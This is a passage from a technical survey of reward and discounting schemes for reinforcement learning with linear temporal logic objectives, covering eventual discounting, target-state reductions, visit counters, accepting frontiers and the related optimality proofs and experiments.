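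Q-learning and related methods adjust their estimates until the estimates satisfy an equation of this kind. If γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) points out that several later methods, including eventual discounting, allow γ = 1, in which case the equation may have many solutions.

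The example has three states. From s₁, one action leads to s₂, an accepting state that loops to itself, and another leads to s₃, which also loops to itself but is not accepting. For s₂, the equation V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂) has the single solution 1. For s₃, the equation is V(s₃) = V(s₃), which any number solves. The correct value of s₃ is 0, but an agent that estimated it as 2 would choose s₃ over s₂ and fail.

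The same thing can happen in the choice between A and B. At the dead end, each update replaces the estimate with itself, so the estimate keeps its initial value. Some designers start all estimates high to encourage exploration. If the estimates start at 1, B's settles at 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 1 = 1 and ties with A's. If they start at 2, B's settles at 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4 and beats A's. A learner whose estimates start too high can therefore choose B, even though eventual discounting correctly ranks A above it.

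Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, even with γ = 1, if the values are 0 in every recurrent class without accepting states. A learner that does not know the process cannot impose this condition directly, because it does not know which states belong to such classes. Starting every estimate at 0 partly solves this problem. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that repeated updates then converge to the true values of a fixed policy. The estimates stay at 0 in recurrent classes without accepting states. From all other states, the run can reach an accepting state, where discounting by γ_B shrinks the error.

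Guaranteed convergence is slow. Let ε be the smallest positive transition probability and k the number of non-accepting states outside those recurrent classes. Every k + 1 updates, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − γ_B)εᵏ. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and k = 5, the bound falls by one part in ten million every six updates. Actual convergence may be much faster, since this is a worst-case bound. The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that each state has its own entry in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state can change the estimates for others, so an estimate that starts at 0 may drift, and with γ = 1 the updates at the dead end do not return it to 0.

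Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, give a fuller solution for tasks that a run can complete in finite time. Their method repeats three steps:

1. It evaluates the current policy with an ordinary discount factor below 1 and finds the states whose value is practically 0, from which this policy cannot reach the target.
2. It fixes the value of those states at 0 and evaluates the policy again without discounting, which gives the true probabilities of success.
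3. It changes an action only if another action is strictly better.

The method uses the discounted values only to find the hopeless states, so they do not distort the final ranking. The agent changes its action only for a strict improvement, so it does not switch to a useless waiting action when the two estimates are equal. Xuan and Wang prove that the method stops at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds of improvement, under conditions that include a small enough threshold for "practically 0". The proof covers reaching a target once and does not extend to recurrence tasks such as GF a.

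### Discounting in methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods use different forms of discounting. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) keeps the two discount factors and makes the rewards differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in an action would change the return. Shao's method also gives rewards only at accepting states, but the size of the reward depends on how many accepting visits the run has made. Shao proves that, for finite processes, the best policy for this reward has the highest satisfaction probability. Comparable guarantees for continuous states and actions remain an open problem.

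Kazemi and colleagues use the average reward for continuing tasks. Average-reward methods can avoid the gap between discounted return and satisfaction probability, but Xuan and Wang note that these methods need additional memory, which enlarges the state space.

Other researchers knowingly return to ordinary discounting. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) train a single policy to follow many formulas. They acknowledge that a fixed discount factor introduces bias and that eventual discounting has better theoretical guarantees, but they use a fixed factor because they find, as Jackermeier and Abate did, that it provides a better training signal. This is probably because, without discounting between visits, a reward a thousand steps away counts in full, and the learner has to work out which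 of many earlier actions led to it.

Abate and colleagues use γ = 0.94 in a small grid of letters and γ = 0.998 for a robot that moves among coloured zones. They also give a reward of −1 for reaching an automaton state from which the run can no longer succeed. Neither choice would prevent the exploit in the example with α = 0.6, even if the automaton recognised the dead end:

| γ | Return of A | Return of B with the penalty |
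|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.998 | 250.3 | 299.6 |

Their trained policies may not take such risks, because many environments offer no choice between a safe slow loop and a risky fast one. But their main measure for infinite tasks counts accepting visits, so it would not show whether the policies take these risks. On the task GF orange ∧ GF gray, for instance, their method averages 24.1 visits and DeepLTL 17.7. Over 1,000 steps of the example, A would make 500 visits and B would average 600, so this measure would also favour B.

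## Accepting visits collected before a run fails

Discounting only at accepting visits removes the advantage of fast loops, but failing runs can still earn rewards. Suppose a robot passes through room A 20 times and then falls into a pit. Its run violates GF a, but the robot has already earned 20 rewards. With this discounting, W, the mean score of satisfying runs, is the same for every policy, but L, the mean score of failing runs, can be greater than 0.

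The size of L depends on how strongly each visit discounts later ones. This is easiest to see in the method of Hahn and colleagues, where the score is a probability.

### Turning an endless task into a target

Hahn and colleagues add a target state t to the product and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run jumps to t with probability 1 − ζ and stays there forever. Otherwise, it continues as it would without t. The agent's only aim is to reach t.

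The learner doesn't need to know any transition probabilities for this. A program tracks the automaton during training and draws a random number after each accepting transition. With probability 1 − ζ, it gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

A run that would have made n accepting visits in the original product avoids every jump with probability ζⁿ, so it reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If n is infinite, it reaches the target with probability 1. Let T(π) be the probability that policy π reaches the target, and let N be the number of accepting visits its run would have made. Then

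T(π) = P(π) + (1 − P(π)) · (mean of 1 − ζᴺ over the failing runs).

W is therefore exactly 1, and L is the mean on the right. For a positional policy π, Hahn and colleagues prove four facts:

- From a recurrent class with an accepting transition, the run reaches the target with probability 1. It would take that transition infinitely often, and the chance of avoiding k jumps in a row is ζᵏ, which shrinks to 0.
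- From a recurrent class without accepting transitions, the run never reaches the target, because only accepting transitions lead there.
- T(π) is never less than P(π).
- If T(π) = 1, then P(π) = 1. If the run could enter a rejecting class, it could do so after some finite number k of accepting visits. It would avoid all k jumps with probability ζᵏ, which is greater than 0, and could then never reach the target.

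The last fact means that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for every ζ only policies with P(π) = 1 can have the highest score. This applies to GF a in any process where the agent can reach every state from every other, because no failure is final there. Kazemi and colleagues prove that their average-reward method converges in such processes and report that it is more effective in continuing tasks than methods based on discounting.

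### Why a high enough ζ is safe

If the best satisfaction probability is below 1, T may rank policies wrongly, and the proof has to limit the difference between T and P. That difference comes from runs that jump to the target before they have settled in a recurrent class. Let f(π) be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. This number is finite, because a finite Markov chain takes a finite time on average to settle. The chance of jumping within k visits is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ), so

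P(π) ≤ T(π) ≤ P(π) + (1 − ζ) · f(π).

As ζ approaches 1, T(π) therefore approaches P(π).

A finite process has only finitely many positional policies. Let f_max be the largest value of f among them, and let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy π* and the best policy that is not optimal. Hahn and colleagues choose ζ so close to 1 that (1 − ζ) · f_max is less than δ. For every policy π that is not optimal, this gives

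T(π) ≤ P(π) + (1 − ζ) · f_max < P(π) + δ ≤ P(π*) ≤ T(π*).

A policy that is not optimal therefore cannot have the highest score.

The designer of a learning agent usually knows neither f_max nor δ, and no single ζ is high enough for every environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) address a similar difficulty with an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability, halves the guess at each stage and simulates the process again. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

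### Twenty visits, or a thousand

Suppose an agent chooses between two paths. The first has 20 accepting transitions and then a dead end, so it never satisfies the formula. Its score is 1 − ζ²⁰. The second has no accepting transitions before it reaches either an accepting loop, with probability 0.5, or a dead end. Its score is 0.5 for every ζ.

The number of visits before a failure can also be random. Suppose a third path leads to a loop with one accepting visit per lap, and after each visit the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down permanently. It is certain to break down eventually, but on average it makes 1,000 visits first. Its score is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.999ζ).

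| ζ | 20 visits, then failure | 1 in 1,000 risk per lap | Success with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

At ζ = 0.9, the agent prefers either of the paths that cannot succeed to the one that succeeds half the time. It stops preferring the path with 20 visits once ζ exceeds 0.966. The inequality in the proof, 20(1 − ζ) < 0.5, is slightly stricter and requires ζ above 0.975. If the path that can succeed did so with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, ζ would have to exceed 0.9974 for the agent to prefer it.

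The fragile loop is harder to rule out. At ζ = 0.999 it still scores just over 0.5, although its satisfaction probability is 0. A designer could easily miss the problem in testing, since about 90 per cent of 100-lap trials would end without a breakdown.

### The "deferred" experiment

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ on the model with two chains of states mentioned earlier, a 41-state model they call "deferred". The agent chooses once between the chains. Chain a has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a region without any. Chain b has no accepting transitions until it reaches a region where the run is certain to be accepted. The satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for a and 1 for b.

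For each value of ζ, they ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments. They then used a model checker, which computes exact probabilities from a full description of the process, to find how often the learned policy satisfies the task.

When ζ was low, the estimates for the two chains were so close that the software treated them as tied and chose at random, so the learned policy satisfied the task with probability 0.5. The estimate for b stayed at 1 throughout, but the estimate for a fell as ζ rose. Once the gap was large enough for the software to detect, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for a reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

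This is consistent with the fact that every ζ works when some policy is certain to succeed. That fact concerns exact scores, and b's exact score is higher than a's at every ζ, but the two can be extremely close. If chain a has 20 accepting transitions, which would fit a model of 41 states, the scores differ by ζ²⁰, or about one millionth at ζ = 0.5. If the software treated scores within 0.01 of each other as equal, it would choose at random for every ζ below about 0.79. In practice, ζ has to be high enough for a learner to detect the difference.

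### Rewards at every visit

Under the original scheme, the agent receives at most one reward per episode, and only at the end. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the random ending but give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. The expected total reward R(π) then satisfies

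T(π) = (1 − ζ) · R(π).

The proof uses the fact that a run can reach the target only once, so the probability of reaching it equals the expected number of arrivals. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching it is (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions. The two schemes therefore rank all policies identically, and the guarantee for a high enough ζ applies to both. At ζ = 0.99, the path with 20 visits earns about 18.2 in total and the path that succeeds half the time earns 50, both 100 times their earlier scores.

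The random ending can also be replaced by a discount at each visit. A run makes its first visit before any jump can happen, and it makes its (i + 1)th only if it has avoided i jumps, which has probability ζⁱ. The expected return is therefore the same if the agent continues without random endings and earns ζⁱ for its (i + 1)th visit. This is visit-based discounting, and with γ in place of ζ it is the eventual discounting of the previous section. Jumping to a target and discounting at each visit thus give failing runs the same expected credit.

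The versions differ in how easily an agent learns from them. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, compare them:

| Version | When rewards arrive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| reach the target | once, at the end of the episode | rewards are rare |
| 1 per visit, random ending | at every accepting visit | total reward varies widely |
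| ζⁱ per visit, no random ending | at every accepting visit | software must allow the discount to depend on the state |

In the second version, the number of visits before the random ending varies widely. On a loop that is certain to be accepted, it averages 100 at ζ = 0.99, with a standard deviation of 99.5. In the third version, every satisfying run earns exactly 100.

Q-learning usually also applies its own discount factor γ at every step. Hahn and colleagues note that the total discount at an accepting visit is then ζγ, which corresponds to γ_B in the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. They regard this separation of roles as clearer, since ζ makes the ranking correct and γ only helps the estimates converge.

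The scheme with two discount factors is still used. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) sets both factors with one number, r. The agent earns r at an accepting visit, and the discount factor is 1 − r there and 1 − r² elsewhere. With r = 0.01, the factors are 0.99 and 0.9999, and a run that makes 20 accepting visits before failing can still score up to 0.18.

### A bound based on visits by failing runs

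The proof for the target method shows that some ζ is high enough, but not how much the agent loses if ζ is too low. Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Let V(π) be the return under eventual discounting, and let O(π) be the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. Their lemma is

|(1 − γ) · V(π) − P(π)| ≤ ln(1/γ) · O(π),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, note that after multiplication by 1 − γ a satisfying run contributes exactly 1. A failing run with n visits contributes 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n · ln(1/γ). The only error comes from failing runs, and it grows at most in proportion to their visits.

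For the path with 20 visits and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.201 and the actual error is 0.182. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.1, which is too large to be useful because both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

Their theorem then compares the policy with the highest return to the best achievable satisfaction probability. The loss is at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O_max,

where O_max is the least upper bound on O(π) over all policies considered. If O_max is 20, the agent loses at most 40 percentage points at γ = 0.99 and at most 4 at γ = 0.999. Unlike the threshold for ζ, this bound doesn't involve the gap δ between the best and second-best policies.

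The factor 2 in the bound is unnecessary. It comes from Voloshin and colleagues applying the lemma twice, once to the best policy and once to the chosen one. But the score never underestimates a satisfaction probability, so an error in the best policy's score can only raise that score, and only the error for the chosen policy matters.

The bound is useful only if O_max is finite. With finitely many states and actions, a finite O_max exists because it is enough to consider deterministic positional policies, and there are finitely many of them. With random policies, O_max can be infinite even in a tiny process. Suppose a robot circles through room A and, after each visit, chooses with probability q to enter a pit. For every q above 0, the robot is certain to fail eventually, but it makes 1/q visits on average before it does. This average grows without limit as q approaches 0, so O_max is infinite.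 Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that such policies are indistinguishable from good ones for as long as anyone could watch them.

They also argue that because computers store numbers with finite precision, the number of policies is always finite in practice. This makes O_max finite but not necessarily small. A policy with q = 10⁻¹⁶ would make 10¹⁶ visits on average, and the bound would be useless for any discount factor a learner could realistically use.

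### Smaller rewards for early visits

In Hahn's and Voloshin's methods, the first visit is worth the most. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, reverse this with an accepting-visit counter, which Shao later reused. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one at each accepting visit and stops at a maximum K. A visit that follows n earlier ones earns a reward Rₙ of at most U. The discount factor is 1 − Rₙ after that visit and γ for steps without a reward.

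Leaving γ aside, a run with infinitely many visits scores

R₀ + (1 − R₀)R₁ + (1 − R₀)(1 − R₁)R₂ + … = 1,

whatever the early rewards are. A run that fails after n visits scores 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − R₁)⋯(1 − Rₙ₋₁). Lowering the early rewards therefore reduces the score of failing runs without reducing that of satisfying ones.

In their experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska increase the reward linearly, with Rₙ = U · n/K until the counter is full. The next table compares this with a constant reward of 0.1, which corresponds to ζ = 0.9. Both columns use U = 0.1, and the rising rewards use K = 10.

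| Visits before failure | Score with constant rewards | Score with rising rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Against an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.5, constant rewards lead to the right choice if the failing run makes at most 6 visits, and rising rewards do so for up to 12. Once the counter is full, the two schemes treat further visits identically, so the counter does little to prevent the wrong choice when a failing run makes many more than K visits.

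Their motivating example is a grid with a row of nine cells labelled a that leads to a dead end. Another route passes through a gate that lets the agent through with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it to a forbidden cell. Beyond the gate, the agent can reach a cell where a holds forever. The agent can satisfy the task, FG a ∧ G ¬c, with probability at most 0.8.

The agent learned the route through the gate with U = 0.1 but not with U = 0.5. This is because the route scores at most 0.8, while nine visits with rising rewards score about 0.31 if U is 0.1 and about 0.88 if U is 0.5. Learning also failed with γ = 0.9, because the ten or so unrewarded steps on the route reduce its score by about two-thirds. Lowering U to 0.01 did no harm in this small grid.

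Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that some U and γ always make the highest-scoring policy optimal, and they suggest how to choose them. Their rule sets U to 1/C, where C is the average number of accepting visits in a failing run. The rule assumes a gap of about 0.5 between the best policy and the next best, and even then it isn't always safe. With C = 10 and constant rewards of 0.1, a path that always fails scores 0.65 and beats one that succeeds half the time. The rising rewards lower the failing path's score to 0.37, so the path that succeeds half the time scores higher.

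They write that a designer who doesn't know C can use the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability as an upper limit. That limit is too low for some processes. In one such process, a chain of ten states leads to a dead end, and only the first state is accepting. At each step, the agent moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first state. It needs ten forward moves in a row to reach the dead end, so it visits the first state 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times on average. The suggested limit is 11 states divided by 1/2, or 22.

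The counter need not make learning harder. The learner keeps one estimate for each pair of environment state and automaton state and leaves out the count, on the grounds that the best action does not depend on the number of earlier visits.

In experiments on three environments, Shao and Kwiatkowska's methods needed fewer training steps than earlier ones, partly because of the counter and partly because they used each real step to update the estimates for every automaton state. These extra updates are possible because the automaton's transitions are known. On a patrol task in a simulated office, learning converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with the extra updates alone and 27.5 with both.

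### Safer settings and rarer rewards

Every method in this section becomes safer as its parameter approaches its limit, which is 1 for ζ and γ and 0 for U. The drawback of approaching the limit is clearest in the version with a target. If an accepting loop takes ten steps and an episode lasts 80, the agent makes eight accepting visits per episode.

| ζ | Score of the failing path with 20 visits | Average visits before a reward | Chance of a reward per episode |
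|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

At ζ = 0.9999, an agent that already follows the perfect policy would receive a reward once every 1,250 episodes on average. In Shao and Kwiatkowska's office task, the largest of their three, the target method needed more training steps than any other method they compared, even though ζ was only 0.99.

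Rewards at every visit arrive sooner, but they don't immediately distinguish good policies from bad ones. With ζ = 0.999, the first 20 visits are worth about 19.8 whether the run later succeeds or fails. If a learner compared the two paths by average reward over whole episodes, it would prefer the failing path until episodes were long enough for at least 41 visits on the accepting loop.

Q-learning does not need whole runs, because each update uses the current estimate for the next state, but its estimates still take longer to build up as ζ rises. Suppose an accepting state loops to itself and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the newly computed value. On average, one visit closes a fraction 0.1 · (1 − ζ) of the gap between the estimate and the true value, whether the agent earns a reward at every visit or only at the target. Closing half the gap takes about 700 visits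 at ζ = 0.99 and about 69,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

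## The accepting frontier: paying for each accepting set once per round

Discounting only at accepting visits stops a fast loop from outscoring a slow one, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two rooms and the corridor. If every entry to room A or room B counts as a visit, a robot that always chooses A makes infinitely many visits and earns the full 1/(1 − γ), as much as a robot that alternates. For alternating to earn more, the rewards have to stop when the robot neglects a room.

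An accepting frontier, which records the sets the agent still has to visit, stops the agent from earning repeated rewards for the same set within a round. Hosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate, Daniel Kroening and several co-authors developed the idea in a series of papers. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) gives the most careful version of the rule.

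### The update rule

Let F₁, …, Fₙ be the accepting sets and let 𝔸 be the frontier. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start, 𝔸 contains all n sets.
2. After each step, the agent earns a positive reward r if the new automaton state belongs to a set in 𝔸, and 0 otherwise.
3. The program then updates 𝔸 for every set Fⱼ that contains the new state:
   - if 𝔸 is not just {Fⱼ}, it removes Fⱼ from 𝔸;
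   - if 𝔸 is just {Fⱼ} and there are other accepting sets, it resets 𝔸 to all the sets except Fⱼ;
   - if Fⱼ is the only accepting set of the automaton, 𝔸 stays as it is.

A round runs from one reset to the next. Hasanbeig and colleagues define accepting sets as groups of states, but the rule works the same way for transitions.

The paper's pseudocode fills the frontier once, before the first episode, and does not refill it for later episodes. An episode could therefore start with F₁ missing because the robot entered room A near the end of the previous one. Refilling the frontier at the start of every episode would prevent this.

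When using neural networks, Hasanbeig and colleagues also add a small random reward, between 0 and m, to every step to break symmetries in the network. A failing run therefore receives small rewards forever. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99, these rewards total at most 100m, so m has to be far smaller than r.

### Sink components

Some automaton states rule out success for good, such as x₁ in the patrol task, which means that the robot has entered room C. Hasanbeig and colleagues call a group of such states a non-accepting sink component. Their definition has three conditions:

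- every state in the group can reach every other;
- the group does not include all the accepting sets;
- no larger group with the first property contains it.

These conditions are too broad on their own. In the automaton for F a, the starting state meets all three even before the agent has reached its first a. As Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, the group must also have no way out.

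In the 2023 version, entering a sink earns nothing and ends the episode, whereas Yuan and colleagues give a negative reward. In one of their experiments, a simulated Mars rover has to visit a series of points along the rim of a crater without falling in. When trained without the negative reward, the rover kept trying the shortest path between two of the points and constantly fell in. After training with the negative reward, it completed the route in all 200 test runs.

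In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) use sinks to make training safer. Their agent sees the labels of nearby places and avoids actions that are too likely to lead into a sink within a few steps. In a version of Pacman, this reduced the share of training episodes ending in failure from 52.69% to 10.77%.

None of this helps when the robot neglects a room. If it always chooses A, it stays in x₀, which is not a sink, so only the frontier can stop its rewards.

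### The corridor with a frontier

In the corridor, room A is one step away and room B is five. A robot that alternates, starting with A, produces this record when r = 1:

| Step | Room entered | Frontier before | Reward | Frontier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F₁, F₂ | 1 | F₂ |
| 7 | B | F₂ | 1 | F₁ |
| 13 | A | F₁ | 1 | F₂ |
| 19 | B | F₂ | 1 | F₁ |

The last two rows repeat forever. A robot that always chooses A also earns 1 on step 1, which leaves only F₂ in the frontier. It enters A again on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, but F₁ is no longer in the frontier, so the robot earns no more reward.

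The next table compares discounted returns at γ = 0.99:

| Policy | 1 for every visit | Frontier reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 50.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| always B | 10.0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A twice, then B, and repeat | 22.1 | 14.6 | 1 |
| alternate | 17.1 | 17.1 | 1 |

With a reward for every visit, adding a second trip to A raises the return. With the frontier, it only delays the next reward.

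The frontier also removes the misleading trend during training. If the robot chooses A with probability p on each trip, it now earns a reward only when it changes rooms, so its average reward is 2p(1 − p)/(10 − 8p). This is 0.083 at p = 0.5, 0.064 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. Without the frontier, the average reward increased with p up to p = 1, where the satisfaction probability drops to 0.

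The same argument works for any number of sets. Suppose a run settles in a recurrent class where it never visits Fₖ. If Fₖ is in the frontier, it stays there and prevents a reset, so the agent can earn at most one more reward for each of the other sets. If the run had already visited Fₖ in the current round, one more reset can happen, after which Fₖ stays in the frontier. With n ≥ 2 sets, the run therefore earns at most 2n − 3 further rewards, which is one reward in the corridor. The proof by Hasanbeig and colleagues does not account for the possible extra reset, but its conclusion that the rewards eventually stop is still correct.

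### What goes back into the frontier

When the last set leaves the frontier, all of these papers also exclude it from the new frontier. Entering room B twice in a row therefore never earns two rewards, even if the first visit completes a round.

A simpler rule would put every set back. A robot could then visit A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A and so on, and earn a reward at each visit. This is harmless in the corridor, because each round still requires visiting both rooms and takes 12 steps. The average reward is 1/6, the same as for alternating, and the discounted return falls slightly, from 17.1 to 16.8. A run that neglects a set could earn at most one more reward than before.

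When there are three or more sets, leaving out the last one has the small side effect of letting a robot skip a set every second round. Suppose the robot has to visit A, B and a distant room D. If visiting D completes one round, D is not in the frontier for the next. The robot can finish that round by visiting only A and B, and it needs D again only in the round after. It still visits D infinitely often.

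The older definitions have two more serious faults if a programmer follows them literally. The first occurs when the automaton has a single accepting set. The 2019 and 2020 versions remove this set at its first visit and then reset the frontier to all sets except that one, which leaves the frontier empty. An agent that satisfies GF a would therefore earn only one reward. The 2023 rule makes an exception for this case, so the agent earns a reward at every visit.

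The second fault arises when accepting sets overlap. The pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* merges all the sets into one pool of states and subtracts states from it. Suppose F₁ contains states 1 and 3, F₂ contains states 2 and 3, and the run alternates between 1 and 2, which satisfies the condition:

- The visit to state 1 removes states 1 and 3, so only state 2 is left.
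- The visit to state 2 earns a reward. But the pool is {2} and F₂ is {2, 3}, so the test for a reset fails, and the subtraction empties the pool.

The agent never earns another reward, although its run is accepting. Keeping a list of whole sets, as in the 2023 definition, avoids this.

### Using a counter instead

The older remedy is to convert the automaton into one with a single accepting set. The standard construction makes n copies of the automaton and uses them as a counter. The run stays in copy i until it visits Fᵢ, then moves to copy i + 1. A visit to Fₙ in the last copy returns the run to the first, and only this move is accepting.

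In the corridor, the robot leaves copy 1 by visiting room A and copy 2 by visiting room B. A robot that always chooses A moves to copy 2 on its first step, stays there and earns nothing. An alternating robot earns 1 on steps 7, 19, 31 and so on, for a discounted return of 8.3 at γ = 0.99. The counter therefore prevents the robot from neglecting a room as reliably as the frontier does, but it gives about half as much reward to a robot that does the task properly.

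The difference is larger with more sets, especially early in training. Suppose an agent chooses among five rooms at random. With a counter, only one room counts at each stage, and the agent needs five trips on average to reach it, so its first reward takes 25 trips on average. With a frontier, the agent earns a reward on its first trip and has earned all five rewards in the first round after about 11.4 trips on average.

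The fixed order can also lengthen the route. Suppose four rooms form a ring, with one step between neighbours, and the counter requires the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Each round then takes at least six steps, although a lap of the ring visits every room in four. With a frontier, every step of a lap earns a reward.

Hasanbeig and colleagues add that automata with a single accepting set are inevitably larger. The frontier avoids the extra copies, but a policy that doesn't take the frontier as input may be unable to determine which room to visit next.

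### Experiments

The test in Hasanbeig and colleagues' paper that most resembles the corridor comes from Sadigh and colleagues. A robot on a five-by-five grid has to visit areas A and B infinitely often and never enter C. Sadigh and colleagues' method used a six-state Rabin automaton, which gives a product of 150 states, and needed 600 iterations. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method used a three-state Büchi automaton, which gives a product of 75 states, and found the same routes in 50 iterations.

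This result does not show how much the frontier helps, because both the automaton and the learning algorithm changed. The three-state automaton also looks like the output of the counter construction. Judging by its transition labels, two of its states test only for B and the third tests only for A, so it already imposes an order on A and B.

The 2023 paper reports 29 tasks and averages ten training runs for each. It compares the number of episodes needed with Büchi and with Rabin automata. It also compares the learned estimate of the satisfaction probability with the exact value wherever a model checker could compute one. Most of the tasks end once the agent has reached one or more goals. The first two in this table require two things to recur:

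| Task | Episodes, Büchi | Episodes, Rabin | Estimated probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol two areas on a grid | 500 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 1 |
| move a cart between two zones while balancing a pole | 100 | 420 | not given | not available |
| visit four areas in order on slippery ice (400 states) | 7,000 | timed out | 0.735 | 0.972 |
| the same with 1,600 states | 5,000 | timed out | 0.947 | 0.947 |

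The estimate of 0.735 has a standard error of 0.235, so the learner was much less dependable on that task than on the others.

In an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, a robot on a 100-cell grid has to visit one target at least once, repeatedly photograph a second target, and keep returning to a user to upload the pictures. It must always avoid obstacles, and it may not visit the user before it has taken a picture. The targets and the user appear in different places at random. When the robot's movements were exact, Q-learning found, within 260,000 episodes, a policy that satisfies the task with probability 1. In a second version, the robot carried out the chosen action with probability only 0.8. Every patrol then eventually hits an obstacle, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. The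 agent still learned to collect rewards before the collision, but this is not an exploit, because no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability.

Yuan and colleagues compare their method with a standard deep-learning algorithm that does not use an automaton. A simulated rover on Mars had to visit two targets in order while avoiding unsafe ground. With their method, it succeeded from 98.8% of starting positions, compared with 21.4% with the standard algorithm. The task ends at the second target, so the result shows the value of guidance from an automaton but provides little evidence about the frontier.

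These comparisons replace or remove the automaton. None of them keeps it and rewards every visit to an accepting set, which would measure the effect of the frontier alone. The main evidence for the frontier is therefore the argument that rewards stop when a run leaves an accepting set unvisited.

### The optimality theorem

According to the main theorem of Hasanbeig and colleagues, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, a policy on the product that maximizes expected return also maximizes the satisfaction probability. The proof uses visit-based discounting with a factor η.

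With r = 1, the expected return multiplied by 1 − η follows the same formula as the score in Hahn and colleagues' target method, with η in place of ζ. A failing run that collects J rewards therefore scores 1 − ηᴶ. The frontier keeps J finite for such a run. Without it, the robot would earn a reward for every entry to either room, so J would be infinite for "always A" and the score would be 1 for every η. With the frontier, J is 1 and the score is 1 − η, which shrinks to 0 as η approaches 1.

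The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The process is finite. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in an earlier *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, state the result only for this case and say that such guarantees are not possible in general for infinite state spaces.
- η is high enough. The theorem says that a suitable value exists but not how to find it.
- The learner finds the policy with the highest return. Q-learning with a table does so in the limit if it keeps trying every action in every state, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.
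- The current automaton state determines the frontier. This is not true of the two-state automaton for the patrol task, where x₀ occurs with three different frontiers.

Under these assumptions, the learned value multiplied by (1 − η)/r also estimates the satisfaction probability, and the estimate approaches the true probability as η approaches 1.

### Risky loops and late failures

The frontier does not prevent the other exploits. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* claims the same optimality for ordinary discounting by time. Its proof treats the return as a constant multiple of the probability of reaching an accepting end component, but the multiple varies with how often the agent earns rewards inside the component.

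An appendix responds to one of Hahn and colleagues' counterexamples. The task is GF p, which has a single accepting set, so a frontier makes no difference. Going left is certain to succeed and earns a reward every third step. Going right succeeds with probability 1 − ν and then earns a reward at every step. The left path has the higher return only if

γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν.

The left-hand side is below 1/3 for every γ below 1, so if the right path succeeds half the time, it has the higher return at every such γ. According to the appendix, some values of ν require γ = 1, which works because episodes are finite. However, the appendix compares n rewards on the left with n rewards on the right, and the left path needs three times as many steps to earn them. In episodes of 300 steps, the right path averages 150 rewards and the left path earns 100, so the agent still chooses the wrong path.

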